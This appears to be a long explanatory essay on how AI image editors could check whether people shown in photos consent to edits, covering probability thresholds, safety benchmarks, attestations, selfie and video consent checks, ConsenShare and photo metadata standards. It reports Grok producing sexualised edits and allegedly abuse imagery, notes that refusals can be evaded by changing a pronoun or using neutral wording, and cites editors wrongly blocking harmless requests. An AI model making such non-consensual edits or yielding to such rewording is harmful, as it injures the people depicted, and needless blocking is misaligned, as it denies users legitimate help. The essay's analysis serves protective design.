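The result depends heavily on *s*, which varies by service. In an app that sells professional headshots, 60% of customers might upload photos of themselves. With the same 90% and 10%, 93% of claims would be true, and 73% would be true even if half of the people uploading someone else's photo lied. The claim is therefore decent evidence in a headshot app but poor evidence in a public reply under a stranger's photo.

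*f* is harder to estimate because it changes once a service relies on the claim. Fewer than 4% of the confirmed sexualised requests in Fontana and colleagues' sample were in the first person, at a time when Grok was also editing for people who wrote "her". If X had started to accept only first-person requests, the other users could have got their pictures by changing one word. A service therefore can't estimate how often people would lie under such a rule by measuring how often they lied before it.

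Adding more clues from the same request helps less than it seems to. Suppose that an innocent purpose, like the pronoun, appears in 90% of honest requests and 10% of the others. A model that treated the two clues as independent would raise its estimate from 32% to 81%. But someone prepared to lie about being Ana will also invent a harmless reason for the edit. If everyone who uses the pronoun, honest or not, also gives an innocent purpose, the second clue adds nothing and the estimate should stay at 32%.

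### How sure the editor has to be

Whether 32% is enough depends on the edit. Let *p* be the probability that Ana consents to this edit, *H* the harm of making it if she does not, and *R* the cost of refusing it if she does. If the service makes the edit, it does harm only when she has not consented, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*H*. If it refuses, the expected cost is *pR*. Making the edit is the better choice when

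(1 − *p*)*H* < *pR*.

Adding *pH* to both sides gives *H* < *p*(*H* + *R*), and therefore

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *R*).

The service needs only the ratio between the two quantities, not their exact values. If a wrong edit is as bad as a wrong refusal, consent has to be more likely than not. The table uses illustrative ratios to give the threshold for four edits, and compares each threshold with the two results for "this is me".

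| Edit | Harm of a wrong edit, relative to a wrong refusal | Consent must be likelier than | If consent is 32% likely | If consent is 9% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting corrected | One fiftieth | 2% | Edit | Edit |
| Hairstyle changed | One quarter | 20% | Edit | Refuse |
| Headscarf removed | 20 times | 95% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Sexualised | 1,000 times | 99.9% | Refuse | Refuse |

A pronoun in the request can't realistically provide strong enough evidence to meet the last two thresholds. If 5% of requesters are the person shown and 90% of them say "this is me", then fewer than about one in 420 of the other requesters could falsely say this for the claim to justify removing a headscarf. For a sexualised edit, the limit would be fewer than one in 21,000.

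What matters is the probability of consent, which can be higher than the probability that Dev is Ana because friends often edit each other's pictures. If there is a 32% chance that the requester is the person shown, and half of the people in the remaining photos would be happy with a new hairstyle, consent is about 66% likely. For a sexualised edit, the probability added by those other photos should be close to zero, because under Benn's argument no one can consent on another person's behalf, and very few people would have agreed to the requester making such an edit.

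The threshold also rises if the service can ask for proof, because Ana then loses only the time it takes to provide it, which lowers *R*. If being asked does her a tenth of the harm the table gives for a wrongful refusal, the threshold for a hairstyle edit goes from 20% to about 71%. A service with a quick way to check should therefore guess less often, even about fairly harmless edits.

Someone could object that making a sexual image of Ana without her consent wrongs her in a way that no amount of convenience for other users can offset. The rule can accommodate this view by letting *H* grow without limit, which pushes the threshold towards certainty, so no inference from a request is ever enough. A service that takes this view needs the calculation only for milder edits.

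### Safety tests judge the picture

To use this rule, a service would need to know how well its model estimates consent. The benchmarks researchers use to compare image systems don't measure this. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,802 test cases, including many in which a harmless picture and a harmless-sounding instruction together produce a harmful result. In the editing cases, three AI judges see the original picture, the instruction and the edited picture, but they must decide by what the edited picture shows, "regardless of intent". Their combined harm ratings correlated closely with human ratings (0.962, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

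By this measure, editing produced harmful pictures in 29.0% of cases with GPT-5 and 51.6% with Gemini 2.5, both since superseded. In a test of four successive instructions, each harmless by itself, the figures were 31.3% and 53.9%. These figures are useful for measuring harmful content, but like a nudity filter, they don't show whether anyone gave permission. *UniSAFE*'s rules mention consent mainly where they forbid using a person's likeness to sell goods without it and depicting non-consensual sexual acts. The rule against explicit nudity applies even to consenting adults.

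The people in the test photos don't exist either. Lee and colleagues generated the inputs with an image model. *VETO* (2026), which tests ways of protecting images from AI editing, also uses synthetic photos, partly to avoid involving real people in harmful requests. This sensible precaution need not rule out a test of consent. A researcher could state whether each invented person had consented and check whether that changes the editor's response.

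Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, came closer to what such a test would need, because they scored the editor's decision, not its output. They paired 660 images, half safe and half unsafe, with nine instructions each. Some instructions were neutral, such as a request to improve the quality, while others asked the editor to hide sensitive content or make it worse. Google's Gemini 2.5 image model blocked 87.1% of the requests with harmful wording, and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini blocked 81.6%. When an unsafe image came with a neutral instruction, the two models blocked only 24.2% and 22.4%, respectively. When the wording was harmful, block rates for safe and unsafe images differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

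Both models are older than the current ones, so the rates may have changed. If newer editors still rely this heavily on the text, clues in the photo will have little effect, and a requester who chooses neutral words will remove most of the evidence the editor uses. The OpenAI model also refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another in a third of cases, although a separate moderation tool had scored the two texts as equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular keywords triggered the refusals. Both models also blocked about a fifth of the requests to hide sensitive parts of an unsafe image, so someone trying to cover herself up in a picture could be turned away by a system meant to protect her. The test included no information about whether the person shown had agreed.

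Ren's study appears to be the only one that varies the evidence of consent directly while keeping the photo and the request the same. Ren searched preprints and major conference listings up to 29 November 2026 and found no earlier work measuring how deployed systems respond to records of permission to use a person's likeness. Ren's systems returned only decisions and text, though, and no published experiment seems to have given image editors the same photo and edit, changed only the pronoun, the purpose or a statement about consent, and recorded which pictures they made. The Reuters test comes closest, but the reporters were checking whether Grok would comply and did not run matched prompts without the warnings, so their figures can't show whether a stated refusal made Grok less likely to produce an image.

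*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) tests whether language models share ordinary people's intuitions about legal concepts, including consent in written stories. People tend to think that someone who agreed because of a lie still consented, and, oddly, they see more consent in some cases where the lie mattered more to the victim. Seven of eight models in the study showed the same pattern, which contradicts legal doctrine. Nobody has tested whether this carries over to photographs, but if it does, a model might accept Ana's agreement as valid even though Dev had lied to her about where the picture would go.

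### Earlier systems asked the people in the photo

Before AI editors, researchers worked on the related problem of cameras capturing people who had not agreed to be in the picture. *Enable Portrait Privacy Protection in Photo Capturing and Sharing* (2014) describes InvisibleMe, a system for smart glasses that lets people in view say whether they are willing to appear and erases those who are not. *PoliteCamera* (2020) distinguishes the target, whom the photographer means to capture, from nearby strangers. The photographer's phone alerts the strangers' phones, and the software blurs the face of anyone who asks. It does not blur every stranger because that would spoil pictures in which nobody minded. *Do You Know You Are Tracked by Photos That You Didn't Take* (2021) treats people who don't know about the photo as a separate privacy case and proposes access controls to protect them.

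All of this work deals with taking or sharing a picture, and the first two systems depend on the person being near the camera. PoliteCamera also needs that person to have installed the app and given it a photo of their face. By the time Dev uploads the party photo, Ana may be in another country and not know he has it. InvisibleMe and PoliteCamera are still instructive because they let people state their wishes instead of inferring them from a pose or a setting.

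*BLINDSPOT* (2025) continues that approach with ways for a bystander to signal a preference directly to a camera, which then blurs or unblurs their face before storing or sending the video. It also considers impersonators who try to change the bystander's preference. An image editor that accepts the claim "this is me" is open to the same attack, since an impersonator can simply type it.

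## Declarations and proof of consent

A service that wants evidence harder to fake than a typed claim can ask the requester for a formal declaration, compare the requester's face with the one in the photo, or ask the depicted person directly. The stronger methods take honest users more time and require the service to collect data about faces.

| Evidence | What goes in | What the service checks | What remains unproved |
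|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | A click when the requester opens an account | That he clicked | Everything about the photo |
| Attestation | A declaration about one upload | That he made it | Whether it is true |
| Selfie match | A live selfie and the photo | That both show the same face | Whether someone is pressuring her, and what the others in the photo want |
| Consent video | A live recording of a spoken statement | Her face, her words and signs of a replay | Whether she spoke freely, and whether she foresaw the result |
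| Asking everyone in the photo | The photo and a database of registered faces | Who is in it and how each person answers | Whether the match is right, and what unregistered people want |

### Terms of service and tick boxes

Most editing services make new users promise not to upload pictures they have no right to use. Dev makes this promise when he opens his account, before any photo of Ana is involved and probably without reading it, while Ana makes no promise at all. The difference between the user and the person pictured has already come up in court, where Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualised images of her and the company countersued. According to Fortune (2026), she argues that X's terms of service do not apply because her case concerns images of her, not her own use of the platform.

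An attestation is the requester's unverified statement about a particular upload. China requires services to prompt users for the edited person's consent in much this way. Venice's *Seedance Face-Media Consent*, a guide for developers who use Venice's service to run Seedance 2.0, documents one example in detail. Seedance 2.0 is a model that can turn a photo of a person into a video. Venice checks every picture or video attached to a request for human faces. If it finds none, the request goes ahead. If it finds one, Venice rejects the request without charge and returns a "needs_consent" error, a list of the inputs that contain a face, and a policy text. The text has the user declare that the likeness is their own or that they have "explicit, legal consent" from everyone shown.

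The program then resends the request with three confirmations. The user accepts the policy text and Venice's terms, claims the legal right to use the likeness, and acknowledges that Venice may screen the upload automatically. If all three are marked true, the video goes into the queue.

Regardless of what the user declares, Venice refuses requests involving a recognisable public figure, and sexually suggestive content when the picture appears to show a minor. The guide lists no such restriction on sexual content showing a private adult, so Ana would depend on Dev's honesty and on any other filters that Venice or the model's maker applies.

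A better form could fix some weaknesses in Venice's procedure. The same words cover "this is me" and "she agreed", so Venice never learns which the user is claiming. A program can send the three confirmations without showing anyone the text, although Venice asks developers to present it to whoever is responsible for the request. Venice also ties the declaration to the exact file, so it asks again if the user crops or resizes the photo, but not if the user resubmits the same file, apparently even with a different instruction. Only the account holder can revoke the consent, so Ana cannot withdraw what Dev declared on her behalf.

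Requiring everyone to tick a box barely separates honest requesters from the rest, and no form can fix this larger problem. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 requesters were the person in the photo. If all 1,000 tick a box saying so, the claim is true of only 5% of them. If half of the other 950 give up instead of ticking it, the claim is true of about 10% of those who remain.

### What a false declaration costs

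A declaration is more useful after something has gone wrong. If Dev lied, he broke a contract with the service, which can sue him and can blame him if Ana sues. xAI first sued a user in July 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reported that the company had accused a South Carolina man of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The lawsuit appears to be the first by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced.

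xAI's second suit, in August, is closer to the problem of consent because the accused man had photographed the children himself. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1619* (2026), the photographer, from Bentonville, Arkansas, allegedly used pictures of a ten-year-old client and other minors as reference images in Grok to create and spread child sexual abuse material. Police arrested him on 10 June and reportedly found about 1,700 abuse images and videos on his phone. He faces more than 200 charges, according to the OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026). These are allegations, and so is xAI's claim that he broke its terms of service.

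xAI argues that the photographer bears full legal responsibility for what he allegedly asked Grok to make, according to gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026). Families of children in the photos have meanwhile sued xAI. Their lawyers at the Potts Law Firm argue that AI companies must put guardrails in place to prevent such harm.

A photographer can truthfully confirm that he owns a picture, as Venice asks in its policy, but no one can honestly declare consent for a sexual image of a child. In this case, a tick box could only have helped to assign blame later.

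Even if xAI wins, its contract with the photographer does not necessarily settle what it owes the children, who never agreed to it. Stanciuc notes that a London claim against xAI will test whether a developer is liable for what its users make. If courts let companies pass all the liability to users, companies will have little reason to build a real consent check, because a tick box will be cheaper. Victims would then have to recover damages from individuals who may have no money.

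### Matching a selfie to the photo

A service can test the claim "this is me" by asking for a selfie and comparing it with the uploaded photo. Face-matching software turns each face into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Two pictures of the same person usually produce vectors that are close together, so the software accepts a match when the distance between them is below a set threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more impostors, but also more genuine users whose photo is old or taken from the side.

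The selfie has to be live, or Dev could hold a picture of Ana up to the camera. A liveness check tests for this, for instance by having the person turn their head or read out a code that has just appeared on the screen.

The formula from the previous section shows roughly how accurate the whole check has to be. Suppose again that 5% of requesters are the person in the photo. If the check accepts 95% of them and one impostor in 1,000, about 98% of the people it accepts are genuine. That is enough for removing a headscarf, where the illustrative threshold was 95%, but not for a sexualised edit, where it was 99.9%. To reach 99.9%, the check could accept no more than about one impostor in 20,000, counting both lookalikes and people who fool the liveness test.

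Selfie matching suits the most common innocent case, people editing photos of themselves. They consent by making the request, unless someone is forcing them to. Matching also compares only two faces, so it needs no database. But it doesn't help someone who has a friend's permission to edit a photo of that friend. In a group photo, a selfie can authorize edits only to the person it matches, so the editor would have to change only that person and check afterwards that the other faces are the same as before.

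### Consent on video

When someone asks to edit a photograph of another person, the person in the photograph has to give consent herself. Companies that make avatars, digital doubles that speak whatever a user types, already require this.

Synthesia asks for a photo and a short video in which the same person says they understand that their likeness will become an avatar that can generate videos. They must also read out a passcode. According to Synthesia's *Photo Avatars Content Moderation*, the company rejects recordings that look edited, staged or replayed, and those in which another person's presence makes it unclear who is consenting. It also rejects anyone who seems confused, coerced or uncertain.

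HeyGen has a similar rule but lets the person record the statement remotely. A customer who wants an avatar of someone else can send that person a QR code, and the person records the statement live on their own phone (HeyGen's *Recording your Consent Video*). The video must show the same person as the avatar footage. Most customers cannot submit a file instead, but enterprise customers can, which brings back some of the risk of a replay.

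D-ID, another avatar company, accepts only webcam recordings. It checks a transcript of the speech against the script, including the changing passcode, then compares the face and voice with the avatar footage. Once a recording passes, the customer can reuse it for later avatars, according to D-ID's *What is the consent process for creating an Express Avatar*.

These companies do not give error rates in their guides, so it is hard to say how much the checks prove. A passcode stops someone from using an old recording of Ana, because she could not have known the code in advance. It is weaker against a generated video, because the software that avatar companies sell to make photos talk could in principle make Ana's photo read out the code.

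The recordings also establish identity much better than they establish what the person agreed to. Pictory's *What is the consent footage needed to create an avatar clone* gives a version of the script for HeyGen avatars, in which the speaker allows HeyGen to use the footage "to build a HeyGen Avatar for use on the HeyGen platform". That sentence doesn't limit what the avatar may say, which is the open-ended permission that Pistilli and Trevelin object to. An image editor could avoid it by changing the script so that Ana reads out the specific edit, the requester's name and the intended use.

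### Sora's cameos

OpenAI tried a more flexible arrangement in Sora, its video app. Users recorded their face and voice to create a "cameo", a reusable likeness that they could let other people use. The recording included a randomly chosen phrase, which served the same purpose as the avatar companies' passcodes. iAfrica reported that OpenAI renamed cameos "characters" after the company Cameo won a legal challenge.

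After the recording, owners had unusual control over how their characters were used. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* says that only owners could decide who used their character, and that they could revoke access at any time. They could also see every video that included it, even other people's drafts, and delete any they disliked. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly*, owners could also set preferences for how the character behaved. Ana could therefore have let Ben use her likeness and refused Dev. She could have seen what Ben made with it, but normally only after he had made it.

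Sora had a weaker check for uploaded photos. Users could make a video from a photo of someone else after attesting that the person had consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. OpenAI applied stricter safeguards to these videos than to characters and watermarked them when users shared them. Still, Dev could have bypassed Ana's character settings by uploading the party photo and ticking a box.

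OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for developers' access (OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). YouTube still has a similar feature, which lets users record a selfie and their voice in an app to make an avatar for short videos. Because the avatar's likeness comes from the live recording and not an uploaded photo, there is no photo of a stranger to check.

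### ConsenShare: finding and asking everyone in the picture

All these methods rely on the requester to bring the depicted person into the process. A research system from 2018 removed that dependence. Olteanu, Huguenin and colleagues, in *Consensual and Privacy-Preserving Sharing of Multi-Subject and Interdependent Data*, designed ConsenShare for people who post photos of others. It needs two independent companies. A hosting service, such as Flickr, publishes the photos, and an identity service, such as Facebook, knows its users' faces. If Carla had posted the party photo through ConsenShare, it would have worked like this:

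1. Ana registers in advance by recording herself with a webcam. The identity service checks that the recording shows exactly one face and stores its feature vector with her contact details.
2. Carla picks the photo, and software on her own device cuts out the faces. For each one, she either leaves it blurred for good or asks for that person's consent.
3. The identity service confirms that no faces remain in the background and signs it digitally. The hosting service checks the signature and publishes the photo with the faces missing.
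4. Carla's device computes the vector for Ana's face and encrypts it so that only the identity service can read it. The vector travels through the hosting service, mixed with other people's, so the identity service cannot tell which faces appeared together.
5. The identity service looks for the closest registered face. If none is close enough, Ana's face stays hidden. Otherwise, Ana gets a notification.
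6. Ana's device creates a pair of encryption keys. Carla's device uses the public key to encrypt the picture of Ana's face, which only Ana can now open. Ana sees her own face in the background scene, along with Carla's name, a description and the intended audience.
7. If Ana agrees, her device releases the private key. The hosting service unlocks the face, checks that it matches the vector Carla sent, and puts it back into the photo. If Ana refuses or never answers, her face stays hidden.

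The check in the last step prevents Carla from sending the vector of a friend who will say yes and then revealing Ana's face.

Olteanu and colleagues tested a prototype on 17,257 photos from Flickr, asking for consent for every face. The photos averaged 2.1 MB, and the uploader sent about twice that because the hosting service and the identity service both receive the background. The hosting service's extra traffic was about 35% of the photo's size. Finding the faces took most of the computing time, at 21.5 seconds on the uploader's computer and 19.6 seconds at the identity service, while encryption took a few thousandths of a second at most. The prototype was not optimised and ran on an ordinary computer, and the researchers cite other work that found faces in under a second. The extra computing and data transfer are therefore not a serious obstacle.

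Accuracy is much less certain, because the experiment left out the search for the matching person, and Ana's consent depends on that search. If the search misses her, her face stays hidden, which is a safe failure. If it picks a lookalike, a stranger sees Ana's face and can agree in her place. The check on Carla's vector will not detect this, because Carla did nothing wrong. The risk grows as more people register, because a larger database contains more lookalikes.

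In a 2017 survey of 321 Facebook users recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 53.6% said they would use ConsenShare, but only 38.9% were comfortable supplying photos to register. Respondents were given a brief description of the system and did not try it, so actual use could be lower.

### Dev's request, done properly

An image editor could combine ConsenShare's method of contacting people with the avatar companies' live recordings. When Dev uploads the party photo, the editor would first identify the people his edit would change. Changing Ana's hairstyle would require only her consent, but putting her in another guest's arms would also require that guest's consent.

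The identity service finds Ana and passes on the request. She sees who is asking, the photo with the other guests' faces hidden, a description of the edit and how Dev plans to use the result. If she agrees, she records a clip of herself on her own phone, reading aloud the description and a new code. The service compares her face with the one in the party photo, using a stricter threshold than the search did, to catch some lookalikes. The editor then makes the picture and shows it to Ana before releasing it to Dev.

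For a sexual edit, Ana has to agree to the description before the editor makes anything, because on Benn's argument, making a sexual picture of her without consent already wrongs her. She then has to approve the result, because she can judge a finished picture better than a description.

A request for consent can itself be harassment, such as when a stranger asks Ana to approve a nude picture of herself, even if she declines. ConsenShare lets people set rules for answering requests automatically, and 92.5% of the survey's participants said they would use one to refuse photos with explicit content. The service should also give Dev the same reply whether Ana refused, ignored his request or never registered. Otherwise he could use the editor to learn whether a stranger is in the database, or find out that Ana turned him down.

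If Ana has not registered, the search finds nobody. If Dev knows her, he can send her a link, as HeyGen's customers do, without needing a database. If he cannot reach her, she may have recorded her wishes in a registry. If she hasn't, the service has no proof and should refuse anything beyond the mild edits it would allow on weaker evidence. It can still do the parts of the job that don't alter her, such as removing a bin from the background.

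### Pressure, children and the dead

A live recording proves that Ana was present, but not that she was free to refuse. Synthesia's reviewers look for signs of coercion, but in a clip as short as HeyGen's, which lasts less than 30 seconds, a frightened person reading a prepared sentence may look much like a nervous one. The risk of coercion is greatest with partners, who can stand beside the camera. In the ConsenShare survey, 27.4% of participants said that someone else had or once had explicit photos of them, and many said the photos came from a current or former relationship.

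A service can make pressure less effective without detecting it. It can contact Ana on her own device, wait a day before acting on a yes to a sexual edit, and let her cancel in that time without telling Dev why the edit failed. None of this would work against an abuser who controls her phone. A service could also refuse to make sexual edits for anyone but the person shown, although that wouldn't help someone whose partner forces her to make the request herself.

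A service should refuse sexual edits of children regardless of who asks or what proof of identity they provide. A parent can reasonably consent to a harmless edit, such as a new background for a school portrait, and ConsenShare lets legal guardians register minors. A service would still need to verify that the adult is the guardian, which a face match cannot do, and separated parents may disagree. Because the service has to guess ages from faces, it will sometimes refuse edits that young-looking adults are entitled to.

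Dead people can't record consent, and Synthesia rejects their photos. OpenAI was slower to restrict videos of them. It temporarily blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made what it called "disrespectful depictions", according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. Scripps News reported that it restricted videos of public figures, including Michael Jackson, only after protests from family estates and an actors' union. Estates can object effectively for famous people, but most dead people have no one to do this for them. Refusing every edit would stop families from restoring their own old photographs. A service could allow repairs and refuse sexual edits, since, if Benn is right, no heir can consent to those for a dead person.

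### Taking consent back

If Ana changes her mind after the picture is made, her options depend on where it is stored. On Sora, the owner of a character could delete videos other people had made with it because OpenAI hosted them, but could not delete copies people had already downloaded. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, downloads would carry a visible watermark and signed provenance data. These can help identify a copy's source, but they don't let anyone recall it. An image editor usually gives the user the file immediately, so Ana has no hosted copy to delete.

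Revoking consent also has limited legal effect. HeyGen's *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* (2024), last updated in May 2026, states that withdrawing consent to the processing of face data does not make earlier processing unlawful. When a customer deletes an avatar, HeyGen destroys the face data within 60 days under its rules for Europe. But HeyGen considers face data no longer personal once it is irreversibly part of a model's weights and nobody can extract it.

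An editor could make revocation more useful by keeping the finished picture on its own servers and giving Dev a link instead of a file. Ana could switch the link off, but Dev could still take a screenshot, so this protects her mainly against careless sharing. Consent should also expire. If a service stored Ana's recording and reused it, as D-ID allows for avatars, the consent she gave for a hairstyle in March might still let Dev edit her picture in December. Requiring a new recording for each edit avoids that, but people who edit many pictures together will find it tiresome.

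### The face data a check requires

Proving consent requires biometric data, meaning measurements of the body that can identify a person. European law gives such data special protection when it is used to identify someone, and HeyGen relies on explicit consent for its face comparison. The company says it deletes the face data used in the comparison as soon as the check is complete, typically within minutes. It keeps the data behind an avatar for as long as the avatar is active. It may also train its models on non-enterprise customers' videos and face data if those customers have agreed.

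A selfie match can follow the first of these patterns, because the service needs the two vectors only once. Asking everyone in a photo for consent can't, because it requires a permanent database of registered faces and a search for each uploaded face, including those of people who never registered. The identity service would receive a vector for every guest in the party photo to find out which guests are registered. ConsenShare gives the identity service the background and the vectors but not the faces. Its designers acknowledge, however, that if the two companies colluded, they could link people's identities to particular photos.

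Someone who avoids face recognition on principle would have to join a face database to refuse edits through such a system. The safest default for them is to block edits when the search finds no match, since this protects them without registration. If the system allowed those edits, people who stayed out of the database because they worry about how their faces are used would have less protection than people who registered.

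## Consent information in the photo file

If Ana's wishes were stored in the photo file, an editor would not need a face database. Image files have room for this information. A JPEG file stores the pixels in one part and text about the picture in other parts, called headers. Software can read and change this text, known as embedded metadata, without altering the picture. A phone usually records the time and camera settings automatically, while someone has to type captions, credits and the names of people shown into photo software.

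The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) defines the metadata fields that most professionals use. Its user guide explains that embedded metadata stays with a file when someone copies it to another computer. However, people often share photos in ways that create a new file, which may not keep the metadata.

### Model Release Status

A model release is a document in which a person shown in a photo allows others to use their likeness. Model Release Status, the field closest to the subject's consent, summarises which releases exist for the people in a photo and their scope. IPTC took it from the PLUS Coalition, a group that sets standards for image licensing. Its possible values are "None", "Not Applicable", "Limited or Incomplete Model Releases" and "Unlimited Model Releases". The *PLUS License Data Format* sets no default, so an empty field shows only that nobody filled it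 in.

Photographers, photo editors and picture agencies fill in the field; Ana doesn't. Ben is unlikely to think of it, because no client asks for a release for a party snapshot. Even professionals can have trouble filling it in. In *Model release metadata*, an undated request to the maker of the photo program Capture One, a user with a project of several thousand images complained that the program lacked the field. The user typed the status into Adobe Bridge instead.

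The label "Unlimited" is someone else's summary of a release the editor cannot see, so it may not mean that every use is permitted. IPTC tells users to apply the label very carefully and to check the wording of the release first. A related field, Model Release ID, can hold a number for each release, but an editor would still have to get the release from whoever keeps it.

A photo also gets only one status. If Ana signed a release and the other guests did not, the right value is "Limited or Incomplete", which doesn't show who signed. Since 2019, IPTC has let software outline a region of a picture and attach any IPTC field to it. Ben could draw a box around each guest and give each box its own status, but it would still only record releases, not which edits each guest accepts.

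### Why a release may not cover an AI edit

Picture agencies collect releases so that clients can use photos of people in advertisements. These releases often let the client crop, retouch or combine pictures, and a client could argue that this permission also covers AI edits. The person in the photo could answer that she agreed to appear in a toothpaste advertisement, and that nobody told her AI might be used to give her a different body.

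Lathrop GPM's *AI Is Rewriting the Rules on Likeness* supports her position as a matter of caution. It advises companies that use Californian talent that generic consent wording is no longer a safe default if they plan to use AI. California makes some contract terms unenforceable if they let a digital replica replace a person's work, lack a reasonably specific description of the intended use, and were agreed without a lawyer or union acting for that person. The rule concerns people losing work, so it would not stop Dev, but it suggests how much detail a usable release needs. If Benn is right that nobody can give open-ended consent to sexual edits, no release would be broad enough to cover them.

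Even a specific job can lead to uses that the person never imagined. In *Legislation Presentation*, Passoja (2026) describes being hired in 2014 to do performance capture for a *Call of Duty* game, in which he played a Belgian geneticist. The game's makers also put his likeness on a multiplayer character, and players committed extreme violence both against the character and while playing as it. Passoja calls this immoral but says it was completely legal because it was technically part of the same project.

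PLUS does have a field about editing, Image Alteration Constraints, which can forbid cropping, flipping, retouching, colourising, removing colour or merging the picture with another. If Ben set "no retouching" and "no merging", an editor that obeyed the field would refuse to change Ana's face or put her in someone's arms. It would also refuse if Ana wanted a blemish removed, because the limits apply no matter who is asking. The field is meant to tell a paying client what the licence allows.

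### How Content Credentials work

Anyone with the right software can type into an IPTC field, including Dev. Content Credentials are harder to falsify. They are signed records of how a file came about, and they follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA (2025) describes them as a tamper-evident way to store a file's provenance, meaning its origin and history. If Ben's camera app supported the standard, it would work like this:

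1. The app writes assertions, which are individual statements about the file. One might state that the app captured the picture at a certain time, and another might hold a thumbnail.
2. The app computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and stores it in another assertion. This is the "hard binding" between the record and the picture.
3. The app gathers the assertions into a claim.
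4. The app signs the claim using an X.509 certificate, the type that secure websites use. As slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) explain, the signature gives evidence of which tool made the claim and reveals later changes to it. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which normally sits inside the file.
5. Whoever receives the file can run a validator. It C2PA specifies as checking the signature and its certificate first and then the assertions, and a changed picture will no longer match its hash.

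When Ben crops the photo in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new manifest that records the crop and lists the earlier version as an ingredient. The file can show an editor which app took the picture, what happened to it afterwards and whether the record is intact, but not whether Ana agreed to the picture or the edits.

According to C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation*, the standard has focused on "machine" identity since version 2.0, meaning the application, service or device that signs the claim. It separates "created" assertions, which the signer makes, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere and which the standard does not attribute to the signer. A statement that Ana had consented would ordinarily be a gathered assertion. The signature would protect it from later changes, but would not be the camera app's assurance that the statement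 was true.

### Human identity and AI use

C2PA refers developers to the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) for information about the people behind a file. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft specification, lets someone prove control of a digital identity and use it to document a "named actor's role" in the file's history. The Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *Reading CAWG identity assertions*, lists government documents, a website, membership of an organisation and a social media account among the accepted evidence. All of this evidence concerns the content creator. Ben could prove that he took the party photo, but Ana has no such role just because she is in it.

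CAWG's other relevant specification, the *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024), is also a draft. It lets a person mark four uses of a file as allowed, not allowed or constrained: data mining, training generative models, training other models and AI inference. Forbidding the first three would not stop Dev, because he is using a model that has already been trained. AI inference means feeding the file to a trained model to get a result, which on a natural reading includes asking an AI editor to change the file.

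This is the closest thing in the two groups' specifications to a machine-readable "do not edit", but it also blocks uses other than editing. If Ben marked inference as not allowed, a service that complied would refuse Dev's request, and it would also refuse to describe the photo to a blind guest. The author, rights holder or signer makes the choice, so Ben could equally allow everything without asking Ana. "Constrained" leaves space for a free-text explanation, but a program would have as much trouble interpreting a serious condition written by Ana as it would the draft's joke example, which permits data mining only on days whose names end in "y".

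None of the 65 fields in the PLUS Coalition's format records whether a person in the photo agreed to an edit. Ben could write a note in a free-text field or one of the ten custom fields, and CAWG's draft also accepts custom labels, but an editor would not know to look for them. The newest IPTC fields, from November 2025, record the prompt behind an AI image, the name of the person who wrote it, and the AI system and its version. A careful service could embed Dev's name and instruction in the edited picture, but it would have no standard field for Ana's answer.

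### Two proposals to add the subject's consent

CAWG knows of the gap. Its Consent Task Force meets every two weeks, according to the group's Decentralized Identity Foundation page, *Creator Assertions Working Group*, but none of the specifications on that page is about the consent of the people shown in a photo.

Passoja, the performer from the *Call of Duty* case, is a member of CAWG and worked on one of the proposals. That proposal would expand the training assertion into several categories that state what others may do with a file, who may do it, under what conditions, and what is forbidden. Each category would be a simple flag that software can read, with a link to a registry for the full terms. Passoja has a personal stake, since he earned only his scan and session fees from a game that he says made over $1 billion. The proposal would help a performer who publishes her own recordings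 and attaches her terms to them. It would do less for Ana, because the assertions would still record the wishes of whoever created the file.

The other proposal focuses on the depicted person. Digital Double Technologies' *Formal Comment* (2026), submitted to CAWG on 7 March, argues that the identity assertion covers only creators, even in the version that CAWG ratified in December 2025. The company wants a separate service that reports whether the person shown currently authorises a given use. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome, as the comment promotes the company's own design and asks for a slot to present it.

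Digital Double Technologies compares the service to a check that web browsers can make. A website's certificate still looks valid after its issuer has revoked it, because the signature and expiry date have not changed. A browser can use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check with the issuer's server whether the certificate is still good. In the same way, an editor would check Ana's current permission instead of relying on what she said when Ben took the photo.

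If Ana withdraws her consent, Ben can update the consent statement inside his file, since C2PA's guidance lets software add or redact an assertion when the picture itself has not changed. The update would not reach copies that other people already have, so Dev's copy would keep her old answer, while a live check would give him the new one.

The comparison already fails at the query step, because a certificate can contain the address of the server to query and a serial number to look up, whereas a photo without metadata contains neither. The service would also need a rule for when the server does not reply. For serious edits it would have to refuse, or Dev could take advantage of an outage. The server's operator would learn each time someone wanted to edit a picture of Ana.

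### How often news photos keep their metadata

A consent field is useful only if it reaches the editor. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) provides the best regular measurement, crawling news sites once a month to count how many photos still have embedded metadata. On 1 November 2026 it analysed 7,350 images from 477 publishers. Only 9.9% of the images had any IPTC data, and 0.54%, about 40 images, had Content Credentials. The crawler found no IPTC data at 377 of the publishers.

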